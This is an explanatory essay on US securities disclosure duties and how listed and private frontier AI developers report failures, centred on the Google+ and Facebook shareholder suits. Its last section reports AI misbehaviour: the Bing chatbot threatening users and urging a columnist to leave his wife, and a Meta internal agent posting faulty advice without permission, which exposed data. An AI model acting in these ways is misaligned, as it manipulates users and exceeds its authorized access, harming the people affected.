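# Private ownership and securities disclosure duties at frontier AI companies

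## What securities law requires of listed and private companies

Securities disclosure rules in the United States govern what companies tell investors about their business, finances and risks. They rest on two statutes that Congress passed after the stock market crash of 1929. The Securities Act of 1933 governs the sale of new shares. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 governs later trading in them and created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces both statutes. Listed companies, whose shares trade on a stock exchange, must file regular public reports with the SEC, while private companies, whose shares do not trade publicly, file no such reports, however large they become.

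Among the developers of the most capable AI systems, Google, Microsoft and Meta were listed or belonged to a listed parent before the middle of 2026, while OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were private. If compulsory reporting makes companies candid, the listed developers should have told the public more about their AI failures than the private ones did. An AI failure is an event in which an AI system, or a safeguard on it, did not work as its developer intended and caused or risked harm. xAI became part of the rocket company SpaceX, which listed on 12 June 2026, and Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026. OpenAI was still private on 5 December 2026.

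A listed company has no general duty to report everything that goes wrong, or even everything its investors would want to know. A listing therefore gives less reason to expect candor than people commonly assume.

### Registration and the forms that follow

A company that wants to sell shares to the public must first register them with the SEC on Form S-1. The main part of the form is the prospectus, which describes the company to buyers. SEC staff comment on the draft, the company amends it, and sales can begin only once the registration takes effect. The staff check whether the disclosure is adequate, not whether the company is a good investment or its products are safe.

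After listing, the company files an annual report (Form 10-K), a report after each of the other three quarters (Form 10-Q), and reports of certain events as they happen (Form 8-K). Regulation S-K governs the descriptive parts of these forms. It dates from the early 1980s and, as Securities Law Blog's *SEC Opens Public Comment On Regulation S-K* explains, covers topics including the description of the business, risk factors and executive pay.

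To see what the forms would require a company to disclose, suppose that on 15 August a developer's coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software on its own, deletes the databases of several hundred business customers. The developer repairs the fault within a week, but some customers leave and others threaten to sue.

If the company were preparing a prospectus at the time, three parts of Regulation S-K would matter. Item 105 requires a discussion of the material factors that make the investment risky. Item 103 covers material lawsuits. Item 303 covers known trends and uncertainties that are reasonably likely to affect revenue or income, such as a steady loss of customers. The company could probably satisfy all three with a few sentences stating that its AI agents have destroyed customer data and that this has led to claims. It would not have to name the model, count the customers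 or explain why the safeguard failed, unless omitting those facts made its disclosure misleading.

The 10-K repeats this disclosure every year, with the risk factors in Item 1A. The quarterly 10-Q covers less, and on risks it has to report only material changes since the last 10-K. A company whose annual report already warned that its agents "may cause loss of data" could argue when filing a 10-Q in November that nothing material had changed.

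The 8-K is the last of the four and the only one designed for prompt disclosure. A company generally has four business days to file it after a triggering event, such as bankruptcy, a change of auditor, the departure of a top executive or the discovery that past accounts are unreliable. AI failures are not on the list of triggers. The nearest item, which the SEC added in 2023, covers material cybersecurity incidents. For these, the four days begin when the company decides that the incident is material, which may be well after it discovers the incident. Whether the August deletion would qualify is a legal question, and the answer could depend on whose computers held the data. An incident in which a model gave a user dangerous chemical advice or deceived its own testers would almost certainly not qualify, though the company could still file an 8-K about it voluntarily.

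So the company would most likely not disclose the August failure until its next periodic report, if it did so at all. The largest companies must file a 10-Q within 40 days of the end of the quarter, which here means by 9 November, about twelve weeks after the event. The wait could grow longer. On 5 May 2026 the SEC proposed letting companies replace their three quarterly reports with a single half-yearly one, Form 10-S, according to RegAlert's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Permit Optional Semiannual Reporting by Public Companies* (2026). A company that chose this option would have no report due after August until its 10-K, around 1 March, six and a half months after the deletion. The plan was still a proposal on 24 November 2026, when Knowledge at Wharton published *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026), in which four Wharton professors object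 that the SEC has overstated the benefits and understated the harms.

Regulation S-K requires companies to disclose some items whether or not they are material. *Optimizing the U.S. Public Company Disclosure Framework* (Committee on Capital Markets Regulation, 2026) treats the lack of a materiality qualifier for these line items as a basic feature of the framework. SEC chair Paul Atkins finds some of them absurd. In *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses the Rise of Texas as a Delaware Rival* (2026), he gave the example of a chief executive who leaves in 2025, whose shareholding the company must still track down and report in a 2026 filing. There is no line item for AI failures, so they enter a filing only through the general requirements, nearly all of which depend on materiality.

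### What "material" means

A fact is material if it is substantially likely to matter to a reasonable investor's decision. The U.S. Supreme Court set this standard in *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). National Industries had bought 34% of TSC and placed five nominees on its board. The two companies then asked TSC's shareholders to approve a deal that would liquidate TSC and swap its shares for National's. A shareholder sued, alleging that the proxy statement left out facts about how far National already controlled TSC and how good the terms were. The appeals court had treated a fact as material if a reasonable shareholder *might* consider it important. Justice Thurgood Marshall's opinion for the Court instead required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder *would* consider it important.

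The plaintiff must show that the missing fact would have carried real weight in a reasonable shareholder's deliberations, but not that it would have changed anyone's vote. The wording lawyers now use most, which Bracewell's *Materiality in Review* (2024) quotes, is that the fact would have significantly altered the "total mix" of available information. Marshall refused the lower bar because managers afraid of liability for every omission might "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information".

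The consequences of most AI failures are uncertain when a company discovers them, and a second case deals with uncertain events. Basic Inc. had publicly denied being in merger talks when it was, and shareholders who sold before the merger became public sued. In 1988 the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether preliminary talks, which might not lead to a merger, were material. Justice Harry Blackmun wrote that this depends on balancing the probability of the event against its magnitude, in light of the company's activity as a whole. NYU Law's *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* describes this as probability multiplied by magnitude, which is a useful shorthand, though Blackmun gave no formula.

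Apply it to the August deletion. Say the company's lawyers see a 5% chance that the claims end up costing $2 billion. The expected cost is

0.05 × $2 billion = $100 million.

The expected cost of $100 million is less than 0.08% of the roughly $132 billion in net income that Alphabet, Google's parent, had in 2025. It is a little over 10% of Anthropic's operating income of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026, or about 2.6% of the $3.9 billion that four such quarters would make. As a share of annual income, the same failure would therefore cost Anthropic more than thirty times as much as Alphabet. The comparison is inexact because it uses operating income for Anthropic and net income for Alphabet.

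Accountants have long used 5% of income as a rough first screen for materiality. For Alphabet in 2025, that was $6.6 billion. A failure with a 5% chance of causing a loss would have an expected cost that high only if the loss were at least $132 billion, and few imaginable product failures would cost nearly that much. The listed companies with the longest record of public reports are therefore also the ones at which an AI failure is least likely to count as material on size alone. The same applies to developers inside larger groups, such as xAI, whose failures are now measured against all of SpaceX.

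Materiality depends on more than size. In Staff Accounting Bulletin 99, issued in 1999, SEC staff warned against treating the 5% screen as a rule, because a small misstatement can hide a change in the earnings trend or a breach of regulations. The Supreme Court has also declined to adopt a numerical cutoff. In a 2011 case, Matrixx, the maker of a cold remedy, had not disclosed reports that some users had lost their sense of smell. It argued that the reports were too few to be statistically significant and so could not be material. The Court rejected that bright-line test and considered the total mix of information available to investors, as Proskauer's *Supreme Court Rejects Bright Lines Materiality Test* recounts. Even a few reports can matter greatly to investors if they concern a company's main product.

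Similarly, an AI developer that sells its models as unusually safe could lose more than its legal costs from one well-documented safeguard failure, because safety is why customers chose it.

Another difficulty is that nobody knows whether 5% is the right probability. Insurers can price the risk of a warehouse fire from thousands of earlier fires, but no comparable record exists for agents that delete databases, let alone for models that help with weapons. A manager who puts the chance at 1% gets an expected cost of $20 million, while one who puts it at 20% gets $400 million, and an outsider would struggle to show that either was unreasonable. The company makes this judgment in private, and usually no one reviews it unless a lawsuit or an SEC inquiry follows.

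Materiality limits what companies must disclose in two ways. First, it is defined by investors' interests, so a failure that injures strangers can be grave and still immaterial if it is unlikely to cost the company much. Atkins wants to base the disclosure rules more firmly on what he calls "financial materiality". Second, materiality depends on the total mix of information available to investors. Once a newspaper has reported a failure in full, the company's own account may add little to what investors know, so the company is under less pressure to file just when the public would most like an explanation.

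### Silence, half-truths and the prospectus

Companies do not always have to disclose material facts. The main rule against securities fraud is Rule 10b-5, which the SEC made under Section 10(b) of the 1934 Act. It prohibits false statements of material fact in connection with the purchase or sale of a security. It also prohibits omitting a material fact if the omission makes the company's statements misleading.

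The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously settled that point in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024). A Macquarie subsidiary stored bulk liquids, including a heavy fuel oil with about 3% sulfur. In 2016 a United Nations agency voted to cap sulfur in shipping fuel at 0.5% by 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the cap in its offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers had contracted for less storage, partly because the market for heavy fuel oil was shrinking, and its share price fell 41%. Moab, an investor, argued that Item 303 had required Macquarie to discuss the cap as a known trend, and that failing to do so was therefore fraud.

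Justice Sonia Sotomayor distinguished pure omissions from half-truths. A pure omission is silence in circumstances that give it no special meaning, while a half-truth is an accurate statement that leaves out a critical qualification. Rule 10b-5(b) covers half-truths but not pure omissions. Moab and the US government reasonably argued that investors know the law requires Item 303 disclosures, so a report that mentions no bad trend implies that there is none. Sotomayor answered that this reading would ignore the rule's words "statements made" and turn a ban on fraud into a general disclosure duty. Moab also warned of "broad immunity" for companies that hide what Congress and the SEC require them to disclose. Under the ruling, the SEC can still enforce Item 303 itself, and investors can still sue when an omission makes a company's statement a half-truth.

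For AI failures, this means that companies run less legal risk by being vague than by being specific. After the August deletion, a company that writes nothing about the reliability of its agents has little to fear from private suits under Rule 10b-5(b), even if Item 303 required it to write something. If it instead writes that "our agents operate under safeguards that prevent destructive actions", knowing what happened in August, it has told a half-truth and can expect a suit. Lawyers know this, and filings are vaguer as a result.

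Section 11 of the 1933 Act sets a stricter rule for the registration statement, which includes the prospectus. It imposes liability if the document contains a false statement of material fact, or omits a material fact that the rules require or that is needed to keep the document from misleading. As the Court pointed out in *Macquarie*, Section 11 by its terms creates liability for a failure to speak. It is also much easier for investors to use. An investor who sues under the antifraud rule must prove that the company meant to deceive or was reckless, and that someone relied on the deception, while a buyer who sues under Section 11 need not prove intent and ordinarily need not prove reliance. Directors and underwriters (the banks that sell the shares) can defend themselves by showing that they investigated with reasonable care. The company has no such defense and can owe as much in damages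 for an honest mistake as for a lie.

This strict liability applies only to what the registration statement contained when it took effect, and only buyers who can trace their shares to that statement can sue, within three years at most. A failure that Anthropic discovered in December 2026 would fall outside its November prospectus. An established listed company's annual reports carry the milder liability unless the company sells registered bonds, which can bring it back under Section 11 because the bond prospectus normally incorporates the latest 10-K. Companies can therefore be expected to be most forthcoming in the weeks before they list, and the prospectuses of SpaceX and Anthropic offer a first chance to check this.

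### Why the warnings are so long

Companies can disclose a lot about their risks without telling investors much. When the SEC extended risk factors from prospectuses to annual and quarterly reports in 2005, Atkins was a commissioner and voted for the change. He and his colleagues expected two or three pages on "what keeps management up at night". By his account, the section is on average one of the longest in the 10-K and is "written by lawyers for lawyers".

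He does not think the rule is to blame, since Item 105 discourages companies from listing generic risks. In 2020 the SEC tried to shorten the risk factor section by requiring a summary whenever it ran longer than fifteen pages. Some companies may have cut their text, but many more kept all of it and added the summary, and at many large companies the section grew.

Securities law gives companies a reason to add warnings to their disclosures. Under a doctrine that judges call "bespeaks caution", a forecast that turns out wrong is not misleading if specific warnings came with it. In 1995 Congress added a similar protection, a safe harbor for forward-looking statements accompanied by "meaningful cautionary statements". The safe harbor does not cover initial public offerings, so a company listing for the first time has only the judges' doctrine. An extra warning adds only a paragraph, while a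 missing one might lead to a lawsuit.

A general warning about AI risk is a poor signal of whether a company has already had serious failures. The sentence "our AI systems may behave in unexpected ways and harm our reputation" could appear in the filing of a company that has had none or of one that has had dozens. In the second case it is a hypothetical risk factor, a warning that something "could" happen when it already has. Such a warning can be a half-truth, because warning investors about the future does not excuse misleading them about the present. This was the central issue in the shareholder suit over the Google+ flaw that Google concealed.

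Atkins has suggested two remedies. The first is a standing list of risks common to most companies, kept outside the annual report, so that each company writes only about its own risks. The second is a safe harbor for companies that fail to mention the effects of well-publicized events likely to affect most businesses. Both might make filings shorter, but neither would require a company to report a particular AI failure. The first could backfire if the list included "risks from artificial intelligence" and developers simply referred to it. This is only a possibility, since his examples were legislation, geopolitics and natural disasters.

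### How a giant company stays private

These requirements apply to companies that have registered shares. Two provisions have allowed OpenAI to raise money without registering its shares, on a scale that once required listing on a stock exchange.

The first is the private placement, a sale of shares to selected investors that is exempt from registration. The theory is that wealthy and professional investors can ask their own questions. Most placements rely on SEC rules called Regulation D, which don't limit the amount raised as long as the buyers are, broadly, institutions or people above set levels of income or wealth. The company then files a short notice, Form D, which gives the size of the offering and the names of its directors and executives but has no section for risk factors.

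The second is Section 12(g) of the 1934 Act, which is supposed to cover companies whose shares are widely held even though they are not listed. A company with more than $10 million in assets must register, and start filing 10-Ks and other reports, once a class of its shares is held "of record" by 2,000 people, or by 500 people who fall below the wealth and income tests. Beyond the $10 million asset test, the company's value doesn't matter. A holder of record is whoever is named in the company's books, so a fund that pools the money of 300 investors normally counts as one holder, unless it was set up to avoid the rule. Since 2012 the count has also excluded employees who received their shares as pay. A company can therefore be worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and be partly owned by thousands of its staff, without reaching the thresholds for registration.

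The threshold constrained companies more before 2012, when it was 500 holders of any kind. Larry Page told investors in Google's 2004 prospectus that the resulting deadline had sped up the decision to go public. If Congress had not raised the number, some of today's AI developers might have faced the same deadline years ago.

Securities fraud law also applies to private companies. Rule 10b-5 covers the sale of any security, including shares sold in a private placement or by an employee in a tender offer (an offer to buy shares from existing holders at a set price for a limited time). In 2018 the SEC charged Theranos, a private blood-testing company, and its founder Elizabeth Holmes with raising more than $700 million by making false claims about what its device could do. An AI developer that lied to its investors about a safeguard would risk similar charges. But the rule governs what a company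 says to people who trade its shares, and does not require it to disclose anything to the public. After *Macquarie*, a company that stays silent and has no separate duty to speak faces little risk of liability under the rule.

### Who was listed on 5 December 2026

Anthropic became a listed company in November 2026. Anthropic (2026) had announced its public Form S-1 on 26 October, with the standard notice that no one could buy shares until the registration took effect. An amended filing on 2 November still gave no price or date, and trading began seventeen days later. CBS News, in *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), reported that the shares were offered at $83 and that the sale raised a record $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion SpaceX had raised in June. Scripps News put the company's value at $1.5 trillion in its headline, *Anthropic begins trading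 as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026).

OpenAI, by contrast, delayed its listing. It confidentially submitted a draft IPO filing to the SEC on 8 June 2026, as CNA reported in *OpenAI files for US IPO after Anthropic* (2026). The SEC allows companies to do this. Its staff review the draft in private, and the company has to publish it only shortly before it begins marketing the shares. In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a listing that year, citing safety work among his reasons, as Ma (2026) reported in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*. Altman said the IPO window had moved to 2027, according to Garfinkle (2026) in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*.

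| Developer | Status on 5 December 2026 | Public SEC filings on that date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Private; confidential draft submitted 8 June 2026, listing put off to 2027 | No prospectus and no regular reports |
| Anthropic | Listed since 19 November 2026 | Prospectus; first 10-K still to come |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, listed since 12 June 2026 | SpaceX's prospectus and later reports; first 10-K still to come |
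| Google | Part of Alphabet; listed since August 2004 | Full series of 10-K, 10-Q and 8-K reports |
| Microsoft | Listed since March 1986 | Full series |
| Meta | Listed since May 2012 | Full series |

The two newcomers have yet to file an annual report, so the only evidence of how listing affects their disclosure is each company's prospectus, written under the strictest liability rules in securities law, and at most a few months of conduct. Only Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta have been listed long enough to show the habits of an established public company.

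### Four tests of candor

Companies disclose failures in legal filings, but also in blog posts, incident reports and the safety documents that accompany new models. A private company may publish these other documents more freely than a listed one. A fair comparison has to count every kind of disclosure and apply the same four tests of candor to each: whether the company told outsiders about the failure promptly, specifically, completely and before others exposed it.

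Promptness is measured by the time between the company learning of the failure and telling anyone outside. The date it learned is often uncertain, so the earliest date on record has to be used. A short delay to fix a security flaw is reasonable, because disclosing an unfixed flaw invites attacks, but any delay after the fix needs another justification.

A specific disclosure identifies the system, the date and what went wrong, so that a reader can tell the failure from any other. An example is "Our agent deleted customer databases on 15 August." A general warning that "AI systems may cause loss of data" is not specific, however long the document containing it.

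Completeness depends on whether the company left out things it knew, such as how many people the failure affected, what caused it, or whether it had happened before. Outsiders can usually judge this only later, when a court file, a leak or a regulator's report reveals what was left out. Completeness also conflicts with promptness, because a company that discloses a failure on the second day will not know much about it. The company can satisfy both by issuing an early notice and then a fuller one.

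The last test, and the hardest to fake, is whether the company disclosed the information before a journalist, researcher, regulator or former employee did. A company that confirms a story on the morning it appears may give a prompt, specific and even complete account that it never intended to give.

The law does not specifically require any of the four. If the company in the August example had said nothing until March and then included one generic sentence in its 10-K, it would have failed every test but might well have broken no rule. The tests also apply only to failures that eventually become public, so a company that publishes every failure builds up a long record, while one that hides them well leaves no cases to judge. The number of known failures is therefore weak evidence of which company is safer or more honest.

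## Google's concealed Google+ flaw and the shareholder suit that followed

The fullest public record of a listed AI developer keeping a failure quiet concerns Google+, a social network that Google launched in 2011 to compete with Facebook. The failure was an ordinary programming mistake, unrelated to AI, in the interface through which outside apps read users' profiles. A leak and a lawsuit revealed details that outsiders almost never see, including when executives learned of the problem and what their staff told them about the consequences of disclosing it. Alphabet also filed two quarterly reports before the flaw became public, so its public statements can be compared with what it knew at the time.

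### From discovery to exposure

Google found the flaw in March 2018. Users could let an app see their own profile and the public parts of their friends' profiles, but since 2015 apps had also been able to read fields that the friends had not made public, such as email address and occupation. Engineers patched the flaw immediately, but they could not tell whom it had affected because Google kept the relevant logs for only two weeks. In *Project Strobe*, Google vice president Smith (2018) wrote that the engineers estimated from those two weeks that up to 500,000 accounts and 438 apps might be involved. Two weeks is less than 2% of the time the flaw existed, so the true number of accounts could be much higher. Smith also wrote that Google had found no evidence of misuse, but this is weak reassurance because nearly all the logs were gone.

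This account comes mainly from the shareholders' complaint, as summarized in the Ninth Circuit's *In re Alphabet, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2021). The judges had to assume that the allegations were true, and nobody has proved them at trial. Around April, Google's legal and policy staff wrote a memo for senior executives about the flaw and other weaknesses the investigation had found. They warned that disclosure would probably trigger "immediate regulatory interest" and put Google in the spotlight "alongside or even instead of Facebook", which was then at the center of a scandal over user data. They also warned that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, would almost certainly have to testify before Congress. According to the complaint, Pichai and Larry Page, who ran Alphabet, decided to tell no one outside the company and to close the consumer version of Google+.

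In the 10-Q it filed on 23 April 2018, Alphabet referred investors to the risk factors in its last 10-K, which included a warning that users might leave "if our security measures are breached". It said there had been "no material changes" to those risk factors, and repeated this in its July 10-Q.

The Wall Street Journal revealed the concealed flaw on 8 October 2018 in *Google Exposed User Data, Feared Repercussions of Disclosing to Public*. Google's lawyers had advised that the law did not require disclosure, according to the summary of the Journal's story in IAPP's *Google to clamp down on third-party access after discovering privacy glitch*. Alphabet's shares fell $11.91 that day, $10.75 the next and $53.01 on 10 October. The news about Google+ probably explains only part of the drop, because most of it came on the third day, when the whole Nasdaq Composite index lost about 4%.

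Smith's post met only one of the four tests, specificity, and the two 10-Qs met none. Google published the post on the day of the Journal's story, more than six months after finding and fixing the flaw, so it was neither prompt nor ahead of others. It named the interface, the kinds of data and the estimated number of accounts, but it was incomplete. Smith listed the criteria Google had used in deciding not to notify users, such as whether it could identify them and whether they could do anything in response, but did not mention the memo or the fear of regulators.

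### Why a warning about the future can mislead

Shareholders sued within three days, and a Rhode Island state pension fund led the case. A district judge dismissed it in 2020. In June 2021 a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, unanimously revived it for two of the twelve statements the shareholders had challenged. These were the "no material changes" assurances in the 10-Qs.

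Judge Sandra Ikuta, who wrote the opinion, focused on whether omitting the flaw made something Alphabet had said misleading. A reader who learns that a breach "could" damage the business will normally assume that the company doesn't already know of one. If it does, the warning is literally true but misleading. Ikuta drew on earlier cases with the same pattern, including one in which a company had counted a large backlog of orders toward its expected revenue without mentioning that customers might well cancel a significant part of it. Tesla, by contrast, had won a similar case because it had told investors that it was already experiencing the kind of difficulty it warned about.

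Alphabet replied that it had no risk to disclose because it had fixed the flaw before filing either report. The judges rejected this argument. Google's business depends on users trusting it with their data, and the patch could not undo three years of exposure. Google still didn't know who had seen the profiles. The flaw had also gone unnoticed for so long that it suggested wider problems with Google's security controls, and the memo covered other weaknesses besides the one engineers had patched. The public might also find out about the flaw, a new risk that the patch did not reduce.

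Alphabet also argued that the flaw was immaterial because it had exposed no financial or medical data and the company's results kept improving. Ikuta answered that an incident can matter to investors without an immediate financial effect. In February 2018 the SEC had advised companies to consider harm to their reputation and the chance of investigations when judging whether a cybersecurity incident was material, and Google's staff had predicted both.

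The judges found it implausible that Pichai would have kept such a problem from Page, who signed the 10-Qs. They inferred that Alphabet had deliberately left it out of the filings to avoid or delay scrutiny. To establish intent, the shareholders did not need to show that executives had sold shares in the meantime.

Claims based on the other ten statements failed. Pichai had told investors in April that Google had a "very robust and strong privacy program", but the judges treated this and similar remarks as corporate optimism too vague to support a fraud claim. Alphabet's head of investor relations had referred callers to the same 10-K risk factors, but this was not actionable either, because it came without the 10-Qs' assurance that nothing had changed. *Macquarie* seems to leave this reasoning intact, because the 10-Qs contained half-truths rather than pure omissions.

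### What the $350 million settled

The Supreme Court declined to review the ruling in 2022, and the parties settled in February 2024 for $350 million. The D&O Diary's *Alphabet Google User Data Privacy Related Securities Suit Settles for 350 Million* (2024) describes this as apparently the largest settlement of a shareholder suit over privacy or cybersecurity, well above the $149 million the credit bureau Equifax paid in 2020. It ranked only about 53rd among shareholder settlements of all kinds.

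Judge Trina Thompson of the Northern District of California approved the settlement that September in *In re Alphabet, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2024). She wrote that it was 25% of the "stretch damages", apparently the most the shareholders could hope to prove, whereas the median recovery is at most about 8%. That implies damages of around $1.4 billion, or about $12 for each of the estimated 113.85 million damaged shares, far less than the three-day fall of $75.67 a share.

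The settlement established little about what happened, because Alphabet admitted no liability and the case ended before a jury heard it or a judge certified the class for trial. The Star's *Google to pay $350 million to settle shareholders' data privacy lawsuit* (2024) quotes a Google spokesman as saying that the company regularly finds, fixes and discloses software issues, and that the matter concerned "a product that no longer exists". The lasting result was the 2021 opinion, which sets out what shareholders must allege to get past a motion to dismiss and binds the federal trial courts where Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters.

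### The question the Supreme Court left open

Facebook, now Meta, faced a similar suit, though the facts were less clear. An academic, Aleksandr Kogan, had used a personality quiz to harvest data on more than thirty million Facebook users, most without their consent, and had passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a British political consulting firm. The Guardian reported the harvesting in December 2015. Facebook asked for the data to be deleted, but in June 2016 the firm's chief executive refused to certify that it had been, according to the facts alleged in the Ninth Circuit's *In re Facebook Securities Litigation*. In its 10-K of February 2017, Facebook still warned only that a failure to prevent improper access "could result in the loss or misuse" of user data. When newspapers revealed in March 2018 that the firm had kept data, Facebook's shares lost nearly 18% in a week.

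Unlike the Google+ flaw, this misuse was partly public when Facebook filed its report, and the district court dismissed the claim for that reason. The appeals court reversed in 2023. Relying on the Alphabet opinion, the majority held that the lower court's approach "overlooks the reality of what Facebook knew" (quoted in The D&O Diary, *Ninth Circuit Revives in Part Facebook Privacy Related Suit*, 2023). Judge Patrick Bumatay dissented, reasoning that the shareholders had not alleged that Facebook knew the misuse had already harmed its business or was about to. In his view, a warning that misuse could harm the business can remain accurate after the misuse, as long as the harm has not yet occurred.

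The Supreme Court took the case and heard two hours of argument on 6 November 2024. *Facebook v. Amalgamated Bank* (Coyne, 2025) describes an example from each side. Facebook's lawyer said that "the road may be flooded if it rains" misleads nobody, even if it rained yesterday. The investors' lawyer said that a student misleads his parents if he tells them he may fail an exam he has already failed. Both intuitions seem right, and the examples differ in what a listener would assume. Justice Amy Coney Barrett doubted that any categorical rule could separate the two kinds of statement, and other justices suggested leaving the matter to the SEC.

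Two weeks later, the Supreme Court dismissed *Facebook, Inc. v. Amalgamated Bank* (2024) as "improvidently granted" in a single sentence, without giving reasons. Coyne suspects that the justices had too few facts about what Facebook knew, and that Facebook had exaggerated the disagreement among the appeals courts. Facebook claimed that one of those courts never requires companies to disclose past events in risk factors, and that six others require it only when harm has already occurred or is "virtually certain". The investors and the US government disputed that account. The dismissal left the 2023 ruling in force but set no rule for the rest of the country.

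The shareholders then returned to the trial court, the Northern District of California, where Judge Edward Davila ruled in February 2026 (*In re Facebook, Inc. Securities Litigation*, 2026). Facebook argued that it would have made no sense to deceive anyone through risk factors "buried in a voluminous SEC filing drafted by lawyers". Davila replied that 10-Ks and 10-Qs exist to inform the market. The earlier press coverage did not persuade him either, since most of the articles had mentioned the data harvesting only in passing and Facebook had merely promised to investigate. The risk-factor claims can therefore proceed over the original misuse of the data, but not over its later retention. Because Davila was bound by the 2023 ruling, his decision does not indicate how courts elsewhere will treat hypothetical risk factors.

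### Whether such suits deter concealment

The argument for deterrence is that executives who expect to pay for hiding a failure will disclose it. But the Google+ suit did not uncover the flaw. It followed a leak, and shareholders can punish only the concealment that fails. Suppose that in April 2018 Google's executives had put the chance of a leak at one in four and had somehow foreseen the size of the settlement. The expected legal cost of silence would have been

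0.25 × $350 million = $87.5 million,

payable years later. Disclosure would have brought the regulators and the congressional hearing almost at once. Even the full $350 million is less than Alphabet earned in an average day of 2025.

Thompson approved the Alphabet settlement six and a half years after Google found the flaw. The Facebook case is moving even more slowly. MLex's *Investors seek class certification in US Facebook securities litigation* (2026) reports that investors were still seeking class certification in August 2026. An executive deciding today whether to disclose an AI failure could reasonably expect to leave the job before the company has to pay anything.

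Executives are also unlikely to pay such a settlement themselves. Thompson's order assigns no part of it to Page or Pichai personally. To the extent that Alphabet paid, its current shareholders compensated people who had bought shares between April 2018 and April 2019. Large pension and index funds were often in both groups, so they were in effect paying themselves, after $66.5 million had gone to the lawyers. Directors may not pay even when they are sued personally. In April 2026 a Delaware court approved a $190 million settlement of claims that Meta's directors had mishandled the Cambridge Analytica scandal, and insurers pay under the deal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Settles Cambridge Scandal for $190M* (2026).

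Shareholders also have to show that the deception cost them money, which in practice means showing that the share price fell when the truth came out. Because the remedy depends on investors' losses, an AI failure that hurt other people but didn't lower the share price would give shareholders nothing to recover. Google settled with Google+ users for $7.5 million, about a fiftieth of what shareholders received.

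The Washington Legal Foundation's *Facebook, Inc. v. Amalgamated Bank* (2024) argues that the appeals court's rule will push companies to report immaterial past incidents and so confuse investors. For AI failures, the greater danger seems to be that companies will disclose too little. A developer could write that its systems "have failed in the past and may fail again", which would probably avoid the problem in the Alphabet case without telling readers which system failed or whom it harmed. SpaceX has gone further and restricted shareholder suits themselves.

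Defenders of private enforcement have good answers to some of this. The Justice Department, which supported the investors in the Facebook case, argued that the ruling created no undue risk of overdisclosure or abusive litigation. The Alphabet opinion partly supports this, since the judges threw out the claims over ten of the twelve statements. Justice Brett Kavanaugh worried that large defendants tend to settle once a motion to dismiss fails, but that is a reason to screen complaints strictly at the start, which Congress has required since 1995. As for who pays, defenders can say that compensation is secondary, because a large settlement and years of questions about internal memos are unpleasant for a company even if its insurers cover part of the cost.

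The best argument for shareholder suits is that without them, a company's failure to disclose may go unpunished. In 2019 the SEC obtained $100 million from Facebook for presenting misuse of user data as hypothetical when it had already happened, but the agency is not known to have brought any case over Google+. Without the shareholder suit, Alphabet's only known payment in the United States over the flaw would have been the $7.5 million to users.

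Google disclosed a later Google+ flaw more quickly. In November 2018 a software update introduced a flaw that exposed data from 52.5 million accounts. Google fixed it within a week and announced it on 10 December, about a month after it arose, in *Expediting changes to Google+* (Thacker, 2018). Shareholders had sued by then, which may have contributed to the quicker disclosure, but Google had other reasons to be quick. Senators had demanded an investigation, and since May a European privacy law had required companies to report data breaches within 72 hours.

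## What Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta report about their AI failures

The Google+ flaw was a failure of ordinary software. Since 2023, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta have also had public AI failures, which anyone can compare with the companies' SEC filings. The filings discuss AI at length, and Microsoft now admits that its AI has gone wrong. But neither Microsoft's AI risk factor nor Alphabet's names any incident, and Meta's account of its lawsuits mentions chatbots only in a list.

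### Who revealed the failures

Microsoft opened a chatbot built into its Bing search engine to testers on 7 February 2023. Within days users were posting conversations in which it insulted or threatened them. On 15 February Microsoft explained in a blog post that sessions of fifteen or more questions could pull the model away from its intended tone. The next day a New York Times columnist published a conversation in which the chatbot declared its love for him and urged him to leave his wife, and on 17 February Microsoft capped sessions at five questions. Microsoft's response was quick and fairly specific, but it came after users had made the problem public. Microsoft may have had an earlier warning, because in November 2022 a tester in India had complained on its support forum that the chatbot was misbehaving.

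Google's best-known AI failure came in February 2024, when users of its Gemini chatbot found that the image generator drew racially diverse Nazi soldiers and refused some requests for pictures of white people. Google stopped it from drawing people on 22 February. A day later, a senior vice president explained on the company's blog that engineers had tuned the system to show a range of people without allowing for prompts where that made no sense, and that the model had also become too cautious. This was a better explanation than Google gave of the Google+ flaw, though both came after others had exposed the problem.

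Meta's failures became public through the press. On 14 August 2025 Reuters published parts of an internal rulebook that allowed Meta's chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, removed the passages after Reuters asked about them, and called them inconsistent with its policies. If the passages were inconsistent with its policies, a safeguard had failed; otherwise the chatbots were working as Meta intended, which would be worse but not strictly an AI failure. In March 2026 The Information reported that an AI agent inside Meta had posted faulty technical advice without permission. An employee followed it, and for about two hours engineers could see company and user data they were not authorized to see.

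Microsoft did better with an error in Copilot, its AI assistant for office software. From January 2026, the error let Copilot summarize emails that customers had labeled confidential. Microsoft told customers in a service notice before a technology news site brought the notice to wider attention in February, but it made no general announcement.

A private company would also use blog posts, customer notices and statements to reporters to report an AI failure. Alphabet's *Annual Report on Form 10-K*, filed in February 2026, directs investors to the blog where Google had explained the Gemini images, but states that nothing on the company's websites is part of the report. A misleading blog post can still breach the antifraud rule, but it lacks the personal certification that the chief executive and chief financial officer must give for a 10-K.

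### What reached the filings

In its July 2026 10-K, Microsoft wrote, "We have experienced, and expect to continue to experience, instances" in which its AI produces unintended consequences, customers use it in unforeseen ways, or it operates against the company's responsible AI policies. Microsoft gave no product, date or number. The wording probably protects it from the kind of claim Alphabet faced over Google+, but readers can't tell whether it refers to the Bing chatbot, the Copilot error, or something that has never become public.

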